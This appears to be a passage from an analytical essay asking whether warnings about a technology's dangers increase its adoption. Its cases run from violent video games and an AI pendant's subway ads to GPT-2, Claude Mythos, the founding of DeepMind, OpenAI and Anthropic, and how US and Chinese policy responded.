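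Whether a campaign reduces adoption seems to depend most on whether the people with the power to stop the technology would miss it. Consumers hardly noticed the benefits of GM crops or nuclear power, since food made from GM soya tastes the same as any other and a lamp works equally well on electricity from coal. Genetic engineering met much less resistance in medicine, where patients could see what they gained from it. Children did love comics, but the adults who ran the newsstands and voted for senators got little from horror comics.

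There is less evidence for the second and third conditions than for the first. Campaigners appear to have won in all three of these cases, and many failed campaigns may have had the same advantages. American shoppers gained as little from GM food as British shoppers did, and American food companies could also have bought non-GM crops, but GM food stayed on American shelves.

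## Sellers who advertise danger

The makers of comics, GM seeds and nuclear reactors told the public that their products were safe, but some sellers would rather people thought their products were dangerous. A politician who says that a video game will corrupt teenagers is also telling teenagers that it is exciting. An expert who warns that an AI system can break into banks may give a bank the idea of using it to find weaknesses in its own software. The seller can profit whether the warning comes from a critic, a journalist or the seller's own laboratory.

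Danger attracts buyers mainly when the quality that makes a product dangerous is also the one they want. The risk of cancer doesn't make cigarettes more enjoyable, so tobacco companies had no reason to advertise it. But the skill that lets an AI system attack a computer network also helps its owner defend one. A warning about this kind of danger can raise willingness as well as awareness in the adoption formula. Adoption here means buying an arcade machine, a game or a gadget, or paying to use an AI system.

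How much a buyer should learn from a warning depends on how often sellers of ordinary products issue warnings too:

**odds that the product is powerful after a warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if it is powerful ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)**

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is much better than its current one, or odds of 1 to 4. If makers issue warnings about 80% of such systems and 40% of ordinary ones, a warning doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or a 33% chance. If every maker warns about every system, a warning gives the company no reason to change its estimate. Warnings are therefore more convincing when the seller gives something up to make them, such as the sales it loses by holding a product back.

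### Death Race and Grand Theft Auto

In 1976 Exidy, a small American maker of arcade machines, released Death Race, in which players drove over stick figures called gremlins. Each one screamed and left a cross on the screen. The company took the name from a violent film, *Death Race 2000*, to profit from its notoriety, according to Kocurek's *The Agony and the Exidy*.

Exidy used the name *Death Race* to attract attention but doesn't seem to have planned the outrage. The Video Game History Foundation's *The Media vs. Death Race* explains that the company had licensed an earlier car-crash game to a distributor that was running out of money. The contract stopped Exidy from selling that game itself, so an engineer changed the pictures and sounds to make a new one. Exidy expected a limited run. In July 1976, an Associated Press story about the game appeared in hundreds of newspapers, and an article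 from the National Safety Council set off another round of coverage that winter.

In December Exidy's general manager told The New York Times that the company had sold 900 machines and that the coverage had increased sales. Former staff later gave very different figures.

| Source at Exidy | Machines before the controversy | Later sales or total |
|---|---|---|
| Pete Kauffman, founder | not given | 1,000 in total |
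| Paul Jacobs, head of marketing | 200 in three months | 3,000 in total, including 1,000 circuit boards sold abroad |
| Ed Valleau, programmer | first run of 1,000, date not given | another 1,000 in two later runs |
| Larry Hutcherson, executive | 5,000 | 1,500 more |

The foundation's best guess is about 2,000 machines, plus some circuit boards. Hutcherson's figure is hard to reconcile with the 900 that Exidy reported at the time. If Jacobs was right about the first three months, Exidy sold about 67 machines a month before the story and roughly 120 to 140 a month from then until December. Monthly sales would have roughly doubled, much less than the growth of more than tenfold that Jacobs described in 1983, which compared the machines Exidy eventually built with its original release.

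Howell Ivy, the engineer who adapted the game, remembered only a slight rise in sales. He thought the publicity mattered more because it made Exidy known across the country and brought in new distributors. The Strong National Museum of Play goes further, arguing that the protests limited Death Race to 1,000 machines but helped Exidy's other games. A former employee quoted by Kotaku Australia said that the company's sales "doubled or quadrupled". There is therefore better evidence that the scandal helped Exidy than that it made Death Race a great success. Exidy stopped making the game in 1977.

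BMG Interactive deliberately sought publicity for the violence in Grand Theft Auto, a game by the Scottish studio DMA Design in which players steal cars and rise through the criminal underworld. The publisher hired Max Clifford, a British publicist famous for selling scandals to tabloids. According to MEL Magazine's *The Sleazeball Publicist Who Manufactured Grand Theft Auto’s Notorious Reputation* (2022), Clifford advised the developers to "shove it down the media's throat". He leaked details of the violence to the press, and politicians discussed the game in Parliament on 20 May 1997, months before its release. When one of the programmers crashed his car, Clifford turned the crash into a story, and the News of the World called the programmer a "sick car game boss".

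Mike Dailly, one of the game's creators, said in GamesIndustry.biz's *GTA* that Clifford "designed all the outcry". His colleague David Jones recalled that Clifford had predicted who would complain and what they would say. Jones denied that the studio had put anything in the game to cause controversy, and said the darker ideas were more fun.

The strategy was risky. MEL Magazine reports that the last stunt nearly got the game banned. The British Board of Film Classification gave it an 18 certificate, which let high-street shops sell it to adults, but not children, in time for Christmas. Sengupta (1997) reported in *'Crime pays' video attacked* that police and parliamentarians were still criticising the game, and that a former Scottish Secretary planned to raise it in the House of Lords.

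Grand Theft Auto sold three million copies in its first three years. Nobody knows how many it would have sold without Clifford's campaign. Paul Farley, one of the designers, told MEL Magazine that the scandal helped but that people would have bought the game anyway because it was fun. The campaign ran mainly in Britain, and MEL Magazine found almost no American reaction to the original game, so sales by country could help show whether the scandal mattered. If the game outsold similar games in Britain but not in other countries, the scandal would be a likely explanation.

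Kocurek argues that controversy generally sells violent games. She notes that only 5% of the games rated in the United States in 2010 were rated "Mature", but five of that year's ten bestsellers were. This is weak evidence, because the bestsellers included sequels in famous series such as Call of Duty and Halo, which would have sold well without a scandal. She also says that military games like these attract less outrage than games about running over pedestrians.

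Her example of Carmageddon, another 1997 game about running people over, is more persuasive. Its small developer could not afford a large advertising campaign, and its co-founder doubted that the game would have succeeded without the violence. But scandal has not always sold games. Atari's Gotcha caused a mild fuss in 1973 because its controllers looked like breasts, and it sold poorly. MEL Magazine reports that later publishers often tried to copy Clifford and failed.

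### The Friend pendant

In autumn 2025 a startup called Friend covered the New York subway with ads for a $129 pendant that listens to its owner's conversations and sends text messages about them. People soon wrote "Surveillance capitalism" and "AI doesn't care if you live or die" on the posters, which delighted Friend's founder, Avi Schiffmann.

Schiffmann told Adweek that he chose New York because he thought people there hated AI more than anywhere else in the country, and that he left white space on the posters for their comments, according to afaqs!'s *AI startup Friend’s New York subway ad blitz met with vandalism, backlash*. He was less certain in *I tried the viral AI ‘Friend’ necklace everyone’s talking about* (Roytburg, 2025), where he admitted that he "wasn't sure it would happen".

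The subway campaign cost $1 million and included 11,000 advertisements. *People destroyed the 'friend.com' AI necklace ads with graffiti* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Friend had sold about 3,000 pendants and received about $348,000 by the start of October. Even if the campaign had prompted every sale, the company would have spent about $333 on advertising per pendant. Some customers had probably ordered before the posters went up, so the advertising cost for each sale the campaign did prompt would be higher. According to *Vandals deface ads for AI necklaces that listen to all your conversations*, Schiffmann told The New York Times that Friend had sold 3,100 pendants, and confirmed that the campaign had not yet led to significant sales.

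Schiffmann said he wanted to sell pendants and to start an argument about friendship and AI, and he did start the argument. He also hoped the campaign would make people more used to the idea of AI companions, which sales in the first few weeks cannot measure.

Friend then opened a free chatbot on its website, and Schiffmann claimed 200,000 users. Gizmodo's *Embattled AI Startup 'Friend' Pivots to Website* reports that when someone objected that he had only typed "Hi", Schiffmann told him he had "created a friend". The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many people kept talking to the chatbot. Notoriety may have persuaded many people to try it, but they also didn't have to buy a pendant or face the embarrassment of wearing one.

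The company relaunched the pendant in July 2026 with a speaker and a price of $249, according to *Friend’s AI pendant returns with a speaker, at double the price* (Popa, 2026). The Gadgeteer (2026) put sales of the original in the low thousands, so there is no sign that a rush of buyers followed the first weeks of publicity. The campaign had also reached Chicago, Paris and Los Angeles, and Schiffmann said the Los Angeles campaign cost $500,000, according to *Friend Is Back With a New AI Pendant* (Wright, 2026).

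We can't separate the effect of the graffiti from that of the posters, because 11,000 ads in one subway system would have made the necklace better known even without vandalism. Any sales the anger added were not enough for the campaign to pay for itself by October. Critics warned that the necklace is always listening, but few people wanted that feature, unlike the violence in Grand Theft Auto, so the warning doesn't make most people want the product.

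### Criti-hype

Critics can also advertise a product by believing too much of what its maker says. Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, called this "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. A promoter says a technology will transform the world, and critics accept the prediction but say the change will be terrible, so readers hear from both sides that the technology is very powerful.

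The writer Cory Doctorow makes a similar complaint about Meta, the owner of Facebook. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects his discussion with Vinsel's term. Doctorow thinks Meta tries to impress investors by exaggerating its ability to make people buy things. A critic who warns that the company can control minds is repeating that sales pitch. Telling advertisers that the system works much less well than Meta claims would probably harm its business more.

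Vinsel also worries about what critics neglect. In a 2024 article summarised in the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained that researchers who say they care about harm often study fashionable technologies that hardly anyone uses yet. Vice has applied his argument to claims that AI will kill everyone.

Criti-hype is a useful description, but Vinsel's argument does not show that it increases sales. A warning also counts as hype only if it exaggerates. An accurate warning about a dangerous system may help the seller too, and the only way to tell an accurate warning from an exaggerated one is to check what the system can do. The answers were very different for two releases, seven years apart, that AI companies limited because of danger.

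### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued a piece of text by predicting the next word and could produce several fairly coherent paragraphs. The company released a small version but held back the full model because it was concerned that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release.

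OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then other researchers had built a copy. The warning looks overcautious for GPT-2, although later models made fake articles and spam very cheap to produce.

OpenAI did not sell GPT-2, and governments did not restrict it. The company began selling access to the model's successor, GPT-3, in 2020. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, five months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, but that is poor evidence that alarm attracted the money. OpenAI had created a profit-making company that March so that it could accept investment, and the deal made Microsoft its main supplier of computing. Microsoft could also judge GPT-2 by the quality of its writing.

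Anthropic gave a more specific warning in April 2026. It said Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company limited access to a few dozen organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It offered up to $100 million in free use and set a price for use beyond that.

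Governments took the warning seriously. The US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of large banks to discuss the risk. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it. The simulation had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would have been harder to attack.

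Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos found. Attackers may not have been able to exploit all of them, but the fixes confirm that the model was finding real faults on a large scale. Anthropic's claims about what Mythos could do therefore held up much better than the fear that GPT-2 would be widely misused. It is harder to know how much damage a general release would have done, because Anthropic did not allow one, and a warning can look exaggerated when the precaution it led to works.

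The test results gave the partners an obvious reason to want Mythos, since their own products contained the flaws. They might have been just as keen if Anthropic had advertised an excellent tool for repairing software and never mentioned danger. The alarm also didn't end the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

Investors had other reasons to be enthusiastic. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by early April, before the Mythos announcement. Wright described the company in July as the most highly valued startup in the world. Revenue growth that fast would probably have attracted investors even if the company had not alarmed anyone.

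Anthropic lost some sales by holding Mythos back, which made its warning more believable than one about a product already on sale. But the loss may have been small if the company lacked the computing power to serve many customers anyway.

### The dispute over danger as marketing

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with tobacco and nuclear companies. Cigarette executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to evidence of harm by calling for more research. Even nuclear companies played down the risk of accidents. AI executives say publicly that their products might one day destroy civilisation.

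Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies advertise danger mainly to influence governments. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination, deepfakes and other existing problems. Then an open letter called for a pause in training new language models. Elon Musk and other executives signed it but did not pause. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a second statement, about extinction. In a September speech Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its words and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had agreed to in the United States. She later pushed to weaken the AI Act. On this account, the talk of extinction made present harms look small and persuaded politicians that only the companies could control what they had built.

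The order of events fits this theory, but it also fits others. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the March letter, is a non-profit that sells no AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the letter. It asked all laboratories to pause together, so a company could support it and still refuse to stop alone. The final AI Act also included extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which were not in the Commission's 2021 proposal. If the companies spread alarm to escape regulation, it did not work very well at first.

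In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport accuses the companies of "doom trolling". He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, but that it can do nothing while less cautious manufacturers exist. His main target is a 2026 Anthropic report about AI systems improving themselves beyond human control. He argues that companies that believe such warnings must stop work at once and try to stop everyone else, and that companies that don't believe them are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

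Newport argues about what the companies ought to do, which doesn't show what they believe. A reader of his article pointed out that fossil-fuel companies in the 1970s kept selling products they knew posed grave risks. AI executives may also sincerely think that somebody will build powerful AI regardless, so it had better be them. That belief is very convenient for them and may be wrong, but it differs from secretly thinking that AI is safe. Another reader replied that fossil-fuel companies hid the danger while AI companies publicise it. This difference suggests that AI companies expect candour to harm them less, or even to help them.

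Many people who warn about AI have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so he could speak more freely about the risks. Some campaigners want companies to stop building frontier AI, which would put the supposed beneficiaries of their warnings out of business. Independence makes a warning more credible, but like the critics Vinsel describes, people who aren't on a company's payroll can still help it sell.

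Alarm can also drive away a company's customers and lead to restrictions on what it sells. Clifford's campaign nearly got Grand Theft Auto banned, and American newsstands stopped selling horror comics after a scandal. A bank may want an AI system that can break into computers, but a school may refuse to deal with the company that makes it. Admitting a danger may make a company seem more honest, as it did for advertisers in experiments by Steinhart and colleagues, but those adverts mentioned risks to buyers, not to people who never bought the product.

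A warning can be good for business and still be true. The flaws that Mythos found in Firefox existed regardless of Anthropic's motives. A company's motives are a reason to check its claims, and in this case outsiders could check them.

### Separating sales from coverage

None of these cases shows how many people would have bought the same product if they had seen the same evidence of its abilities without the alarm. An experiment could. Suppose a company showed three descriptions of an AI system to three groups of 1,000 businesses, chosen at random, with these invented results:

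| Description | Businesses that buy |
|---|---|
| General description | 40 |
| Description with impressive test results | 60 |
| Description with the same results and a warning of danger | 55 |

The warning lost five customers, and the test results more than made up for the loss. Anyone who compared only the first and last groups would wrongly credit the warning with 15 extra customers.

However, every business in the experiment hears about the system, whereas in real life a warning may also make more businesses aware of it. If the warning raised that number from 1,000 to 2,000, and 5.5% of them still bought the system, the company would have 110 customers instead of 60. An unknown startup could gain many customers this way, much as new novelists gained readers from bad reviews. A company that nearly every business already knows would gain few from the coverage and could frighten some away.

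Researchers without a company's cooperation could compare launches of similar systems with and without alarming announcements, and check whether orders rose above their earlier trend. They would need to count customers who kept paying for several months. Comparing orders between countries would help if the alarm had made news in only some of them.

Companies' own records would be the best evidence of intent. Emails in which sales staff asked researchers for a more frightening announcement would support Newport's charge, while requests to tone it down would suggest that the sales staff thought the warning was bad for business.

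## Warnings that led people to build AI

Unlike sellers who advertise danger, someone who hears a warning may have no product yet and decide to make one. In this section, adoption means deciding to build AGI by founding a company, financing one or starting a state project.

A warning about AGI can lead someone to found a laboratory to build it. Suppose a listener believes the warning that AGI is possible and would give its owner enormous power, or kill everybody if nobody could control it. If the listener also thinks somebody will eventually build AGI whatever campaigners do, they will want a careful person to build it. Most people consider themselves careful, so the listener may decide to build it themselves. A listener who thought governments could stop AGI would not have this reason to build it, so the belief that AGI is inevitable matters as much as the warning.

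A warning can backfire even if very few people reason this way. For example, a warning might reach 10,000 engineers and investors, put 500 of them off working on AGI and lead two to found laboratories. A survey of the 10,000 would suggest that the warning had worked, but two rich laboratories could easily hire replacements for the 500. A reader of Ngo's *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026) argued that drawing attention to AGI will inevitably make some people race towards it, either because they reject the argument about safety or because they hope that winning will give them influence over how AGI turns out, and that the founders of AI companies come from among these people.

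### DeepMind's first investor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, is probably the best-known person to have warned that AGI could kill everyone. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to LittleSis, the investor Peter Thiel helped fund the institute's annual conference on AI.

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, went to the conference in 2010 to look for money. *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, recounts that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting. He knew Thiel loved chess, so at a party at Thiel's house he talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Thiel invited the founders back the next day and later invested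 about $2.25 million, Business Insider reports.

Several accounts agree that DeepMind met its first investor through Yudkowsky's institute. There is much less evidence that a warning persuaded anyone to build AGI. Hassabis and Legg had already decided to build it, and Legg had given talks about the risks. Thiel seems to have liked the idea partly because it was unfashionable. Another *Book review* of Mallaby's history says that Thiel stopped investing by late 2012, when he thought the field had become too expensive and too mainstream. Thiel also did not come to share Yudkowsky's fears. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports that in a 2025 lecture he described the modern Antichrist as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky.

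In 2010 hardly anyone besides the institute took AGI seriously enough to hold a conference on it, though a conference of people who saw no danger in AGI could have introduced Hassabis to Thiel just as well. The institute also did more than issue warnings. In a comment on Ngo's retrospective, the writer Wei Dai points out that for years it planned to build a safe, self-improving AI with its own small team. It had therefore concluded that somebody careful should build AGI first, which is the idea critics now accuse it of spreading.

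### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, which gave people who feared AGI a particular company to worry about. That summer the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how AI could escape human control, and Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers and people worried about AI together at a conference in Puerto Rico. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) recounts that Musk and Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, signed an open letter about AI safety there and were among OpenAI's founders months later. The order of events suggests that the conference influenced them, but thousands of people eventually signed the letter, and almost none of them founded an AI company.

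An email from Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, is much better evidence. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. On 25 May he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. OpenAI launched publicly that December. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

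Altman therefore put the whole chain of reasoning in writing, before the decision and within three months. The email does not prove that fear was his main motive. Ambition could have led him to the same proposal, and he had good reason to use an argument that Musk would like, since he was asking for support from a rich man known to be afraid of Google's AI.

On 3 February 2023, Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", according to Smoking Robot (2023). He said Yudkowsky had got many people in the field interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when the idea was far outside mainstream opinion, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Alton's *The end is nigh* repeats the claim about OpenAI as a sign of Yudkowsky's influence.

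Altman was there, so his account deserves some weight. But Yudkowsky had been publicly criticising AI companies, and saying he had helped create them was an effective way to tease him. Altman also did not say in the tweet whether Yudkowsky's influence came from arguing that AGI is possible or from warning that it is dangerous. Yudkowsky had written a great deal about both, and an enthusiast who never mentioned danger might have interested Altman just as much.

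### Anthropic and the fear of OpenAI

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Landau-Taylor says they justified this with ideas about alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Amodei had led the scaling up of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time. The group did not trust OpenAI to build AGI, just as OpenAI's founders had not trusted Google.

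Public warnings probably influenced the founding of Anthropic less than that of OpenAI, because Anthropic's founders were already building powerful AI and were choosing where to do it and under whose control. Disagreements about OpenAI's leadership could explain their departure without any general fear of AGI. OpenAI had reportedly considered deals with China and Russia before Amodei left (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West*, 2026). But concern about safety helps to explain why they started another AI company instead of joining an existing one.

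The claim that Anthropic's founding sped up AI as a whole is an inference. Two companies competing for customers may well move faster than one, but the researchers who left OpenAI would also have sped it up if they had stayed.

### Landau-Taylor's argument

Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, thinks the pattern is now too clear for campaigners to have any excuse for missing it. He says they inspired ambitious people to build AGI by spreading the belief that it is achievable and supremely powerful. They also gave the builders money and staff. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker worried about AI risk, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 in return for a board seat. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose chief executive was a major donor to similar causes, invested $500 million in Anthropic. From 2015 to 2022, the leaders of AI companies recruited openly at conferences of effective altruists,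 many of whom are concerned about AGI.

He also argues that they could have foreseen the result. In 2013 he asked two leading figures, one of them the head of MIRI, why they expected an awareness campaign to help when it might inspire people to speed up the research. He recalls that both already knew the objection and thought it entirely plausible that they would make things worse, and that neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm. He admits that he had expected a race with foreign governments rather than the one that followed between American companies.

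Landau-Taylor's evidence about money and staff is stronger than his evidence about inspiration, but it has little bearing on the effect of warnings. A foundation can fund a laboratory without warning anyone, and a protester outside OpenAI's office doesn't give it money or researchers. He also overstates how much DeepMind relied on the movement for its early funding. He calls Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, a critical early investor, but Tallinn's fund joined only in the second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

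### Ngo on alignment research

Richard Ngo has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and is now very critical of the people he worked with. He uses the word "pessimization" to describe how people tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), he writes that the alignment community wanted to make progress on safety faster than on the power of AI systems, but instead helped three companies push towards AGI.

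His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Safety-minded researchers at OpenAI developed the method for language models. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times as large. The method later helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use, and ChatGPT drew many billions of dollars into the industry.

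Paul Christiano, the most influential of these researchers, has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo doubts this because the small model did so well in the comparison. That evidence has a weakness, because the small model was trained to please the raters who then judged it.

Few people at DeepMind paid much attention to language models until Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI. He knew that OpenAI had models more than ten times as large as any it had released. He could not say so openly, but he urged his new colleagues to catch up. In 2020 he helped start work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

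None of this shows that a public warning makes people build AI. Human feedback improves a chatbot whether or not anyone has heard of AI risk. Warnings may have contributed indirectly by attracting talented people to alignment research, where their work made AI products better. If so, the problem came from the jobs these people took, and a campaign would avoid much of it by urging its supporters not to take those jobs. Ngo is more hopeful about the movement to pause AI than about the rest of the alignment community, although he doubts that its members think clearly enough about politics.

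Ngo makes his claim about warnings separately, through an analogy with the First World War. In it, a group in 1905 talks so much about how devastating modern weapons will be that several great powers open new weapons laboratories. Some of the group's leaders then go to work there on more accurate weapons, hoping to spare civilians, and the results attract huge investment. The opening of the laboratories represents Landau-Taylor's complaint about awareness campaigns, and the work on accurate weapons represents Ngo's own complaint about research. The analogy illustrates his claim but provides no evidence that warnings have this effect.

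The head of Anthropic's team on scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to check) replied that Ngo had counted the downsides of alignment research but assumed that its benefits were near zero. Many of the most obvious faults in AI products are alignment problems, so fixing them will nearly always make the products more valuable. He also argued that today's systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly do not. Ngo accepted that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of that to luck. Ngo argues that people who keep achieving the opposite of what they promise should not have much power, though he does not claim to know that faster AI progress has been bad for the world.

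### What would have happened anyway

Deep learning, the use of large neural networks, was advancing before OpenAI existed. In 2012 a University of Toronto team that included Sutskever won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, using two graphics cards made for video games. Google bought the team's company the next year. Facebook opened its own AI laboratory under Yann LeCun. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* notes that warnings about AGI have never convinced him. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design on which OpenAI based GPT. None of these advances depended on a founder who feared AGI. Even Ngo thinks large language models would have appeared without OpenAI, because computing power kept getting cheaper.

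They might have appeared later, though. Google had the transformer and far more money than OpenAI, but OpenAI was quicker to bet on making language models very large. *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down* argues that no other major organisation had a solid plan for reaching AGI, and that perhaps nobody would replace these three if they closed.

Other companies have since come very close to the three leaders. On Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, Meta's Llama 3.1 was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024. A year later Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI, matched OpenAI's o3. But these latecomers were copying something that ChatGPT had already shown to be possible and profitable, and xAI is hardly independent of the early warnings, because Musk was one of the people they reached.

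Even if the warnings brought the founding of a laboratory forward by several years, they may have sped up the technology by less. Suppose the warnings led to a laboratory that opened in 2015 and took seven years to make a successful chatbot, finishing in 2022. Without them, a rival would have started in 2019. With cheaper chips and other people's research to build on, it might have needed only five years, finishing in 2024. The warnings would then have brought the founding forward by four years and the chatbot by two.

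Some people at the AI companies used similar reasoning to defend moving quickly. They argued that if cheap computing power accumulates unused, progress will be dangerously sudden once somebody uses it, so it is safer to use it as it becomes available. Ngo thinks they applied this argument so freely that it could excuse speeding up almost anything. The rival in the example catches up faster, but the world still gets the chatbot two years later.

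Whether those two years were a loss depends on who would have built AGI instead. One of Ngo's readers argued that Anthropic has done more good alignment work than another company in its position would have done, and will probably support efforts to pause. Ngo credits Anthropic with not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. If the alternative was a company that took no interest in safety, founders who worried about AGI may have improved matters even while speeding up its development. But such founders would also want to believe this, and it assumes somebody else would have taken their place at about the same time.

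Researchers who held back because of a warning are much harder to find than the famous founders who listened to the same warnings. This selection bias makes warnings look more harmful than they were. A member of a Prague group that studies complex AI systems said that in early 2023 its researchers discussed several promising ways to make language models more capable, but left them unpublished and worked on theory instead. He complained that people get almost no credit for steps they do not take. Ngo gives the example of a researcher who knew, more than a year before it was widely known, that models reason better when they write out their steps. As he understands it, she kept fairly quiet for fear of speeding up AI.

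Nobody can know what would have happened since 2010 without Yudkowsky, and most of the witnesses have a stake in how the story is told. Founders, for example, look better if they wanted to protect humanity than if they wanted to get rich. Records from before a decision are therefore better evidence than later interviews or tweets. Altman's 2015 email is the best such record so far. Similar letters from other founders and their investors would help, especially if they showed that a warning had persuaded people to leave other work for AI.

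### What governments hear

Landau-Taylor expects campaigners to repeat the mistake with governments. He argues that if they persuade the United States government that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous for private companies, it will take over the research for military purposes rather than stop it, as it has with every powerful new technology of the past hundred years. In his view, officials would act on the claim that AI is powerful and disregard the warning that it is dangerous.

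Warnings do not always increase a technology's adoption. In 1969 President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons, and in the 1980s the government restricted the chemicals damaging the ozone layer. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and secretly expanded its own programme, so a state that gives up a weapon cannot be sure that its rivals will do the same.

The usual precedent for Landau-Taylor's fear is a letter that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. The physicist Leo Szilard, who wrote most of it, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. The letter told President Franklin Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. It recommended that the government secure a supply of uranium and help speed up research.

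Roosevelt set up a committee, which at first provided $6,000. The project grew enormously only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was practical. The letter began the government's involvement but was not enough to produce a bomb. It did not backfire in the ordinary sense, because Roosevelt did what it asked. Szilard was warning that an enemy might get the technology first, not that America should avoid it. Altman gave a similar warning when he wrote to Musk about Google. Germany turned out to be far behind, and Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that it would fail.

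Withholding research can also draw attention to it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb in secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

A memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, a close ally of Osama bin Laden, is better evidence that an opponent's warnings can backfire. Reporters from The Wall Street Journal found it on a computer they obtained in Kabul after the Taliban fled in 2001. Al-Zawahiri wrote in April 1999 that al-Qaeda became aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about them. Al-Qaeda then started a small biological weapons programme, which the American invasion interrupted. The group never carried out a biological attack.

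The memo records that warnings directly raised awareness, and its writer had no obvious reason to flatter the people who gave them. But al-Qaeda already wanted to kill large numbers of people, and a former member testified that it had tried to buy uranium in the early 1990s. The warnings suggested a new method to a group that was looking for one. Warnings could also draw attention to a little-known way of misusing AI, but this is much less likely with AI itself, which every government already knows about. A warning could still make a government more willing to build AGI by persuading it that AGI is near or that a rival is close to having it.

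### American and Chinese policy

If governments heard only that AI is powerful, their policies would focus on winning and leave out the danger. The clearest American example came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. People who warn about AGI had done much to spread the idea that it would be decisive, and the commission treated that idea as a reason to get there first.

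But the American government's first big response to the warnings of 2023 was regulation. That October President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". *Winning the Race*, the administration's plan of July 2025, still called for agencies to test advanced systems for risks to national security and supported research into how AI systems work and how to control them.

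Vance was rejecting the warnings, so they probably did not persuade him to race. The administration's stated reasons were economic growth and competition with China, which would have existed even if nobody had predicted that AI could kill everyone. The commission's recommendation fits Landau-Taylor's prediction much better, but Congress did not have to follow that recommendation.

China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Observers often link that plan to the year before, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a champion of the board game Go. If they are right, a demonstration of AI impressed Chinese officials more than any warning. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI, but also described its risks as unprecedented and said it must remain safe and controllable. That July China proposed an international organisation for cooperation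 on AI. A plan published in August focused mainly on spreading AI through the economy rather than racing to AGI.

These statements do not suggest that talk of catastrophe led to a Chinese project to build AGI, but a government would be unlikely to announce a secret one. Official speeches are also a poor guide to motives, because a state racing to build AGI would have good reasons to talk about cooperation. Budgets, chip orders and government instructions to laboratories would be better evidence.

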